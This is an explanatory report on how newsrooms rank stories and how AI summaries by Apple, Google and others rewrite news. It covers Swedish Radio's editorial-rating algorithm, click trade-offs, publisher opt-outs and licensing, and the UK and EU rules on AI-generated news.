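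### Swedish Radio leaves clicks out

Sweden's public broadcaster, Sveriges Radio (SR), ranks its news by editors' judgment. Its software uses the labels that editors attach to each story, whereas most commercial publishers automate their pages with data on audience behavior, according to Stockholm University's page on Torbjörn Rolandsson, who wrote a doctoral thesis on SR's system.

SR publishes about 360 audio news clips a day, according to the Reuters Institute's *How Swedish Radio balances AI and journalism without falling for hype*. Before a clip appears, an editor rates it in three ways, which the broadcaster's Olle Zachrison describes in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society* (2020):

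- Magnitude: is the story extraordinary, large, standard or light?
- Public service values: does it come from a community that SR rarely covers, include the people affected, take listeners to the scene, convey strong emotions, use sound well, or arise from contact with listeners?
- Life span: will it date quickly, like a traffic report, or stay relevant, like an investigation?

Software turns the ratings into a score that determines the clip's place in the app's playlists and on SR's websites. The score starts to fall as soon as the clip is published. In Zachrison's example, an important story with strong public service values might start with 25 points and go straight to the top. A couple of hours later, a new story with average ratings will overtake it.

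Suppose a report from the meeting about the maternity ward starts with 25 points, a routine story starts with 15, and every score falls by four points an hour. The ward report's ten extra points keep it ahead of newly published routine stories for two and a half hours. If scores fell by only one point an hour, it would stay ahead for ten hours. The rate of decay therefore sets the weight of editorial value against freshness, just as w sets its weight against clicks in the blended score.

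### Workarounds and side effects

Zachrison told Gartry that some digital editors at SR feel the algorithm is a "straitjacket". They get around it by pinning stories to the top or changing publication times. In the example above, moving the ward report's publication time forward by two hours would restore eight points. Editors who disagree with a story's position also have an official option, which is to change its ratings, Zachrison explains in Hamburg Media School's *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison* ("Five Questions for Olle Zachrison"). A new rating records what the editor thinks of the story, whereas a false publication time hides the disagreement and makes the data less accurate. Frequent workarounds may also be a sign that the score omits something editors care about.

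In the first months, local newsrooms rated most stories "standard". This limits what the system can do, because when nearly every story has the same rating, the system orders them by freshness.

The scores have changed how journalists work. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography based on fieldwork at SR between 2018 and 2023, found that reporters spent less time at their desks and used sound more creatively to convey a sense of place. It argues that the organization changed mainly because the rating categories rewarded certain kinds of reporting and the resulting data let managers continuously audit the newsroom and intervene, rather than because of the sorting itself. According to *Managing Public Service* (2022), an earlier study of the same project, managers had not planned this but discovered further uses for the data as the project went on.

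Zachrison is proud that reporters get out more, and told Gartry that the ratings bring public service values into the discussion early, since "you can't slap on an affected voice" five minutes before publishing. A reporter who goes to the maternity ward is more likely to meet the midwives. But the local newspaper's reporter disproved the authority's vacancy figure by checking staffing records, which earns no points for being on location. Once a score affects a story's prominence and managers watch it, journalists have a reason to produce what it measures.

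Leaving clicks out of the formula has not ended the pursuit of attention either. Two of the public service criteria, strong emotions and compelling storytelling, also attract listeners. Rolandsson found that managers urged journalists to shorten clips and add appealing background sound for distracted digital listeners, which blurred the line between public service and commercial practice.

SR may not have to give up much popularity for its values. *Technology and values aligned* (Kocik, 2023), an article on a software company's blog, reports that stories with the broadcaster's public service values get 28% more engagement. But the algorithm puts these stories in better positions, where more people would play them anyway. To find out whether listeners prefer such stories, SR would have to place some of them at random.

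### Who gets their values into the system

SR could build its ranking around editorial ratings partly because it has less need to make money from its news. At a commercial publisher, editors have to negotiate with colleagues responsible for revenue and with those who build the software. In *Balancing Needs and Values*, van Es and Nguyen (2026) studied this process at a leading Dutch online news platform, using workshops and interviews with journalists, editors, chief editors and the technical team. Participants tended to prioritize technical features that fit immediate business goals, which van Es and Nguyen attribute to practical constraints rather than bad intentions or a lack of interest in other values. They also found that some participants had reservations and misconceptions about recommenders, which makes it harder for them to argue for an alternative.

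The FD experiment shows that practical constraints can decide which editorial values are tested. Staff had also wanted the recommender to surprise readers, but the live test included only freshness. Surprise and diversity could be left out without anyone arguing against them.

Other values are even harder to build in. Van Es also co-leads *Beyond clicks! Value-driven recommendations*, a project with the publisher DPG Media. The project's list of possible values includes political neutrality and news that people can understand. Either would need a definition and checked labels, even if a language model produced the labels, whereas click data are available from the start.

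Anna Schjøtt Hansen and Jannie Møller Hartley followed a Danish regional publisher's personalization project for *Designing What's News*, which describes editors struggling to build timeliness and local relevance into the algorithm. The proposals included an expiry time for every article and a minimum share of local news. According to Gartry, the publisher later abandoned the project and now uses the algorithm only for a newsletter. Hartley blames departments that worked in isolation, too little support and unresolved editorial concerns. Agreeing on values is apparently not enough if no one has the time and authority to carry them out.

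### The case for paying attention to clicks

Editors can be too quick to assume that clicks conflict with good journalism. If the newspaper keeps the ward story at the top for a week and nobody opens it, nobody learns about the consultation from the article. Verma argues that most publishers produce much that the public never discovers, and that helping people find the stories that matter is a service to society.

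Revenue also pays for reporting. Suppose the newspaper earns €1 million a year from advertising and a higher editorial weight reduces its clicks by 5%. If advertising income falls in proportion, it loses €50,000, perhaps the salary of the reporter who checked the staffing records. An editor who ignores that loss may order the front page well but have less reporting to publish.

Low traffic can also reflect a real fault in a story, such as a vague headline like "Authority opens consultation on service reconfiguration". With the headline "Your maternity ward may close: have your say by 30 June", the story's click score might rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and it would then overtake the transfer rumour at an editorial weight of 0.30 instead of 0.42. Better headlines therefore let a newsroom give important stories prominence with less editorial weight. "Your maternity ward is closing" might attract even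 more clicks, but it presents a possible closure as a certain one, so the editorial score also has to account for accuracy.

These arguments justify using clicks to measure how well a story reaches people, but they give weaker support for letting clicks decide which stories deserve to reach people, especially at a public service broadcaster.

### When a good summary costs a page view

An AI summary can sharpen the conflict because readers may get what they need without opening the article. Suppose 10,000 people see the ward story on the newspaper's front page. With only a headline, 1,000 of them open the article and 700 read as far as the closing date of the consultation. The newspaper then adds a three-bullet summary that includes the date. 4,000 people read the summary, but only 600 open the article. More than five times as many people now know the date, but page views have fallen by 40%.

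If a page view earns two cents, the newspaper loses €8 on this story. The same loss on 40 stories a day would come to about €117,000 a year. A subscription newspaper risks less, since subscribers pay the same whether they spend ten seconds or ten minutes on a story, and they may value the time they save. Putting the bullet points at the top of the article instead of on the front page keeps the page view but may shorten the visit.

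The loss may be small, since AI answers in *The Washington Post*'s search barely changed the share of readers who opened at least two articles. But people who search an archive may want more detail than people who glance at a front page.

A recommender trained on clicks can make matters worse. FD's system, for example, treated every link that a reader saw but did not click as a negative example. Such a system treats a reader who learned the closing date from the bullet points the same as one who did not care. If the ward story's click score falls by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.3, it needs an editorial weight of more than 0.5 to stay ahead of the transfer rumour. Otherwise, the newspaper would show the story to fewer people because its summary had told readers what they needed to know.

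Click data would also favor summaries that withhold information, such as "The consultation has a deadline that every parent should know". A newsroom can rule this out in its editorial standard by requiring the summary to include any fact readers need to act. It can also leave stories with front-page summaries out of the click data, or count the time readers spend on the bullet points.

The newspaper could test whether the trade-off is worthwhile by showing summaries to a random half of its readers for a few months. It would compare page views, return visits and cancellations between the two halves, and ask a sample of readers from each what date the consultation ends.

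## What can publishers demand of outside AI companies, and what does the law require?

Suppose a local newspaper sends its readers the alert "Health authority proposes closing maternity ward", and a phone's software shortens it to "Maternity ward to close" beside the newspaper's logo. No editor approved those words, and perhaps nobody at the newspaper will ever see them. A newsroom can check its own summaries before publication, but this rewriting happens afterwards, on a device it does not control. Readers can usually tell when an answer comes from a chatbot, but an alert under the newspaper's logo looks like the newspaper's own work, so the newspaper will probably get the blame.

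### Apple's false alerts

In December 2024, some BBC readers saw a false notification summary saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. New software on the latest iPhones had produced it by condensing notifications from apps. Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines* reports that the BBC complained to Apple and said audiences must be able to trust any journalism "published in our name", including notifications.

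Apple did not respond until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. By then the BBC had complained again. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence summaries are still screwing up headlines* reports that one summary had named Luke Littler the world darts champion the day before the final.

Apple first offered to label the summaries more clearly as AI-written. Until then, only a small icon had marked them, as heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* explains. Critics replied that this did not go far enough, since a label would not correct a false summary. Later in January, after further mistakes with other publishers' headlines, Apple switched the summaries off for all news and entertainment apps. Reporters Without Borders wanted them to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No language model can meet that standard, and newsrooms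 don't meet it either.

Apple brought the summaries back in July 2025 in a test version of its next operating system. Users now choose which categories of app get summaries, and Apple labels news summaries and puts them in italics (MacRumors, *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps*, 2025). Anyone who turns on news summaries sees a red warning that summarization may change a headline's meaning, and can report problems to Apple (9to5Mac, *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*).

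The summaries may also have become more accurate. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reports that its writer used to notice about one wrong summary a week across all apps and could recall none since the feature came back. This evidence comes from one person's phone, though the writer also looked for reports of new controversies and found none.

The BBC got Apple to pause a feature that rewrote news headlines in about a month, without a contract or going to court. It probably helped that the errors were easy to show in a screenshot and that the feature was optional, so Apple lost little by pausing it. But the new settings let the phone's owner, not the publisher, decide whether Apple rewrites the publisher's headlines.

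Apple has since become more cautious in some ways. In June 2026 it instructed a test version of Siri to refuse to summarize a web page when given its address, according to Mendes (2026) in *Apple tells Siri AI to clearly refuse requests to summarize URLs*. Two months later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Apple was in talks to pay publishers for up-to-date news in Siri, according to Pearl (2026) in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*.

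### Google's rewritten headlines

Google met similar criticism and carried on. In late 2025 it began testing AI-written headlines in Discover, the personalized feed in its phone app. Some of them, from the test and afterwards, were false:

| What the article reported | Google's headline |
|---|---|
| Valve's new games machine will not be priced like a console (Ars Technica) | "Steam Machine price revealed" |
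| A faster wireless charger usually makes little difference (9to5Google) | "Qi2 slows older Pixels" |
| The US had not reversed its ban on foreign drones (PCMag) | "US reverses foreign drone ban" |

The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* points out that such headlines resemble the clickbait Google's own Discover rules forbid. Google first called them "a small UI experiment", according to Android Authority. By January 2026 it was calling them a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction", 9to5Google reports. A notice that AI wrote the text appears only after the reader taps "See more".

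Google says these are titles for trending topics, not replacements for publishers' headlines. But they look like headlines and often link to a single story, according to CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026). Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) warns that readers may therefore blame the publisher.

User satisfaction is a poor test of accuracy here, as it was with *The Washington Post*'s podcasts, because someone who reads that the drone ban is over and never opens the article has no reason to complain.

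In March 2026, the technology site The Verge found that Google was also rewriting headlines in ordinary search results. Google told CJR that this was a small experiment to match titles to people's queries and that it did not plan to roll the feature out. Another test, Web Guide, adds an AI-generated description to every search result. AI Overviews, which Google launched in 2024, answer the query themselves. They now have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. CJR reports that *The New York Times* found about one in ten of their answers to be wrong.

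### Blocking and opting out

A publisher can ask AI companies not to crawl its website by listing their crawlers in a file there, though a crawler can ignore the request. EU copyright law gives such requests some force by letting publishers reserve their rights against text and data mining in machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. But copyright protects the wording of the ward story, not the fact that the ward may close, so an assistant can still get that fact from someone else.

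Publishers used to be able to keep their work out of Google's AI Overviews only by disappearing from Google Search. Testimony in a US antitrust case showed that their work could still appear in AI Overviews even if they had refused to let Google train its AI products on it, CJR reported.

This changed after the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) intervened. In June 2026, Google began testing a switch that removes a site from AI Overviews, AI Mode (its chatbot-style search) and AI Overviews in Discover. Google promises that using the switch will not affect a site's ranking elsewhere in search. All websites worldwide have had access since August 31, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). Google does not include the rewritten headlines in Discover among its examples of what the switch covers.

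Few publishers seem eager to use Google’s AI opt-out. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) describes an industry panel that urged publishers to try it. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes the head of one publishing company, who said in November that "everyone is holding off".

Publishers hesitate to opt out because they could lose more visits than they gain. Suppose 10,000 people search for news of the ward and get an AI Overview that links to the newspaper. CJR reports that people click the links in these summaries about 1% of the time, so the newspaper gets at most about 100 visits. If it opts out, it loses those visits, and Google can still build the answer from the health authority's press release. The newspaper comes out ahead only if more than 100 extra people then open its ordinary search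 result.

The newspaper cannot make this comparison without knowing how many clicks it gets from AI features. Google's reports have shown how often a page appears in those features but not how often readers click on it. The CMA gave Google until December 3, 2026, to supply click data to UK publishers, and Google has not confirmed that publishers elsewhere will get it.

The switch also doesn't let a publisher leave AI Overviews but stay in AI Mode, and controls for single pages are not due until March 2027. According to Tobitt, Google has reportedly threatened to exclude from its pilot AI deals any publishers who opt out. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* calls the opt-out a theoretical right.

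Opting out may make things worse for readers. If the newspaper withdraws, its name no longer appears beside Google's mistakes, but the answer about the ward loses the only source that had checked the staffing records. A writer at Search Engine Land makes a similar commercial argument, that Google will show another site in place of one that opts out.

### Licensing, testing and campaigns

A license can set conditions that a switch cannot. The newspaper could require an assistant to link each claim to the article that supports it, never attribute to the newspaper a claim the article does not make, and correct reported errors within an hour. It could also ask for regular tests and the right to end the contract if too many answers fail. A national publisher might get some of these terms, but a local newspaper has little to bargain with, because an assistant can answer nearly every question without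 it except those about its town.

Publishers and AI companies rarely disclose their contracts in full, so it is hard to know how many include terms on accuracy. In 2025, the Tow Center asked AI search tools to trace quotations and found that a licensing deal did not guarantee accurate citations. A license also covers only the publisher's own articles, but an AI tool may combine them with other sources in its answer.

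David Buttle, who founded a coalition on AI standards for publishers, thinks Google wants to send publishers just enough traffic that they stay in its AI products without demanding payment, according to Abu-Fadel. The CMA could also intervene on fair payment, but in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), it proposed to wait 12 months to see how its first measures worked before deciding whether to do so.

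Publishers can test AI products and publish the results without the companies' agreement. The EBU and BBC's study found serious faults in 45% of answers, which gave publishers a figure that politicians and journalists could quote. The companies have sometimes reacted quickly to such tests. Microsoft, for example, said it had improved Copilot's election answers. But the companies decide what to fix, and they can easily dismiss a test of last year's models.

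In May 2025 the EBU and WAN-IFRA drew on their findings to demand five steps under the name "News Integrity in the Age of AI", with the support of thousands of media outlets, according to The Star's *AI developers should counter misinformation and protect fact-based news* (2025). They want AI companies to use news only with its originator's permission, and the source behind an answer to be "apparent and accessible". EBU (2025) presented the initiative as a call for collaboration among the media, the public, policymakers and technology companies.

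A later campaign, "Facts In: Facts Out", focuses on accuracy, arguing that if accurate reporting goes into an AI tool, accurate information should come out. FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN* quotes Liz Corbin, the EBU's director of news, as saying that AI is not yet a reliable source of news and that the industry is not making this a priority. InPublishing reports that the organizers stress they are inviting AI companies to a dialogue rather than blaming them. The organizers' tone is sharper in *World News Day*, where Corbin and Peyrègne argue that the companies do not take their tools' shortcomings seriously enough.

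The "Facts In: Facts Out" campaign has given publishers a common position, which matters because AI companies can otherwise play them off against each other. But the organizers' statements describe what they hope AI companies will do, not what the companies have agreed to do. Apple gave way over specific false headlines that anyone could understand, whereas the campaign asks a whole industry for a general improvement, and no single company suffers much if it does nothing.

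### The rules at a glance

As of December 2026, two UK requirements and three EU regulations bear most directly on these disputes.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK publisher requirement | Google, for AI output shown to UK users | Accurate attribution, but no limit on factual errors | Attribution should take account of source diversity |
| UK fair ranking requirement | Google | No | No, only objective and non-discriminatory ranking |
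| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish text on matters of public interest | No, only disclosure | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms, with extra duties for very large platforms and search engines | No general duty | Very large services must assess risks to media pluralism |
| European Media Freedom Act | EU member states and very large platforms | No duty on AI answers | Supports access to a range of independent media |

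### Google's duties in the UK

The CMA can impose special rules on companies with great market power. It placed Google in this category for general search in October 2025. CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) sets out the decision of June 3, 2026 that led to the new switch. Under the requirement, summarized in CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers withhold their content from its generative AI, explain how it uses that content, supply figures on how users engage with it, and take reasonable steps to attribute it clearly and accurately. "Publisher" means anyone who puts content on the web, from the BBC to a travel agent.

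The CMA's first draft would have gone further on accuracy by requiring Google to ensure and measure the factuality of its AI answers, and the guidance mentioned factuality metrics. Google objected that these figures would reveal sensitive information to competitors and be of no use to publishers. The CMA dropped the metrics, reasoning that AI answers cannot always be completely accurate, that figures from Google alone would not let anyone compare services, and that it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than its rivals. Google still has to explain what it does to ensure and measure factuality, but it does not have to report how well this works.

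A correctly attributed claim can still be false. For example, the health authority's press release might wrongly give 11 vacancies, and an AI Overview might repeat that number with a link to the release.

The CMA also declined to require a complaints procedure for publishers whose work Google misattributes. It considered this too burdensome because Google's index contains several billion websites. It pointed to Google's existing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and to publishers' ability to withdraw any page that causes problems. This is the weakest part of the decision, because readers who do not know that an answer is wrong will not press the thumbs-down button, and a newspaper that withdraws a correct article because Google misreported it suffers for Google's mistake. Google itself argued that withdrawing single pages would not solve systematic problems. A procedure limited to news publishers,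 or to errors about named people, would have been much smaller.

Google also objected to the duty of attribution. It argued that it already had good reasons to credit sources, and that having to name every source that made a "significant contribution" could mean showing dozens of irrelevant ones. The CMA removed that phrase but kept the duty.

A second requirement followed on June 17. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank ordinary search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including within its AI features. This protects a newspaper from arbitrary demotion but does not require Google to show more than one side of the ward dispute.

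### When the EU requires a label

Article 50(4) of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the text is artificial. There is an exception for criminal investigations and another that matters much more to newsrooms. It has two conditions, and both must hold:

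- The text has undergone human review or editorial control.
- A person or organization holds editorial responsibility for its publication.

If a reporter checks the three bullet points on the ward and the newspaper takes responsibility for them, the law requires no label. If the newspaper generates a different summary for each of 20,000 readers and nobody reviews them, it must disclose that they are AI-generated, even though it is just as responsible for the text. The disclosure must be clear and reach readers by the time they first see the text. A notice hidden behind a "See more" button would probably not meet that requirement.

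The Act does not define how thorough the review must be, so an editor who reads a summary once for style might satisfy it. The rule therefore gives newsrooms a reason to have someone review every text, but compliance doesn't depend on whether the review helps. A false summary complies if it carries a label or an editor has reviewed it.

It is less clear how the article applies to outside companies. A search engine that rewrites a headline for millions of people may well be publishing text to inform the public, but an assistant that answers one resident's question in a private chat may not be. A separate rule in Article 50 requires chatbot developers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

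### Recommenders and media freedom in the EU

The Digital Services Act covers the ranking of stories. Under Article 27, online platforms must explain the main criteria of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including why some count more than others, and describe any options users have to change them. Small companies are exempt. Under Article 38, very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

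A newspaper's own front page usually falls outside these rules, because the Act defines a platform as a service that stores and spreads other people's content at their request. A local newspaper can therefore rank its articles by predicted clicks without explaining this to anyone. The Act also predates the widespread use of AI assistants. Its definition of a search engine includes services that return results "in any format", which could cover an assistant that searches the web but is unlikely to cover one that answers only from its training.

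Turning off profiling does not necessarily make news more diverse, since the platform may simply show everyone the most popular stories.

Articles 34 and 35 come closer to covering editorial values. They require very large services to assess the risks their systems pose to media pluralism, civic debate and elections, among other things, and to take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. The assessment covers AI summaries in a search engine if they are part of the service. But the Act sets no target for how many viewpoints or outlets people should see, so a company has considerable freedom to decide what counts as a risk and what to do about it.

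The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, mainly protects media from interference. Article 3 requires member states to respect people's right to a plurality of editorially independent media. Article 5 requires them to ensure that public service media are independent and impartially offer a plurality of information and opinions. Article 5 is the clearest statement of editorial values in the five sets of rules, but it applies to governments and public service media, not AI companies.

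Under Article 18, a very large platform must normally give a recognized news outlet reasons and 24 hours to reply before it removes the outlet's content or makes it less visible for breaking the platform's terms. To qualify, an outlet must declare, among other things, that it does not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. Like the AI Act, this requirement favors newsrooms that keep an editor involved. Article 18 does not apply to search engines, and it covers only restrictions on content, so an outlet has no say under it if a platform summarizes an article badly.

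From May 2027, Article 20 will give people the right to change the default settings of devices that control access to television and radio services, but it will not help newspapers when phones rewrite their alerts.

### Should the law require accuracy and prominence?

None of these rules limits how often an assistant may get the news wrong. Supporters of such a limit can argue that pressure from readers and publishers does not make assistants more accurate. Readers seldom notice errors, so they do not switch to a better assistant, and a publisher that opts out removes good sources from the answers. False statements also harm people who never see the answers that mention them.

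The main objection is that a regulator who enforces accuracy has to decide what is true. A government could use that power against reporting it dislikes, and companies might avoid trouble by refusing to answer questions about politics. This is a serious objection to a duty to tell the truth, but a much weaker one to a duty to represent cited sources faithfully. An inspector can establish that the newspaper wrote "proposes" and the assistant wrote "will" without taking a position on the ward. The drawback is that an assistant may faithfully repeat a false press release.

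Such a duty could also rely on published error rates instead of a fine for every mistake. If independent checkers spent two hours on each of 1,000 answers a month, they would need 2,000 hours, or about 13 full-time staff, for each large assistant. Google or OpenAI could easily pay for this, but a start-up could not, so the duty should apply only above a certain size, as the strictest parts of the Digital Services Act do. Applying it to all large assistants would also largely remove the CMA's worry about singling out Google.

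Prominence is harder to regulate. Its supporters want assistants and search engines to favor public service or other trustworthy news. There are precedents in television: EU law allows member states to require prominence for audiovisual services of general interest, and the UK's Media Act 2024 requires it for public service broadcasters' apps on televisions. For the ward consultation, a similar rule could bring the local broadcaster's report to people who would otherwise get only the authority's version. But an AI answer doesn't have a fixed number of places, as a television menu does, and may draw on five sources in one paragraph. A regulator would have to decide whether prominence means the first link, the most citations or the most influence on the wording.

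Someone must also decide which outlets qualify. In Hungary, assistants warned users most often about the public broadcaster, which was aligned with Viktor Orbán's government. A law that gave prominence to public service media would have promoted that broadcaster's reports instead. Lists of trusted outlets can also favor incumbents. If the criteria include years of operation or membership of a press association, a website that two of the ward's midwives start next month will not qualify, however good its information. Some members of the EBU and WAN-IFRA would benefit from such lists, so any criteria these organizations propose deserve close scrutiny.

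AI companies' assistants already favor some outlets and warn against others, so leaving the decision to these companies does not make it neutral. Different assistants can make different choices, though, while a law imposes one choice on all of them. Google's Preferred Sources feature avoids both problems by letting people select the outlets they want to see more often, but it does little for people who have never heard of their local newspaper.

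The case for a duty of faithfulness is therefore stronger than the case for prominence. If governments do require prominence, they could limit it to narrow questions where a local source is plainly relevant, such as those about a consultation in the user's area, and let a body independent of ministers and publishers choose the outlets.
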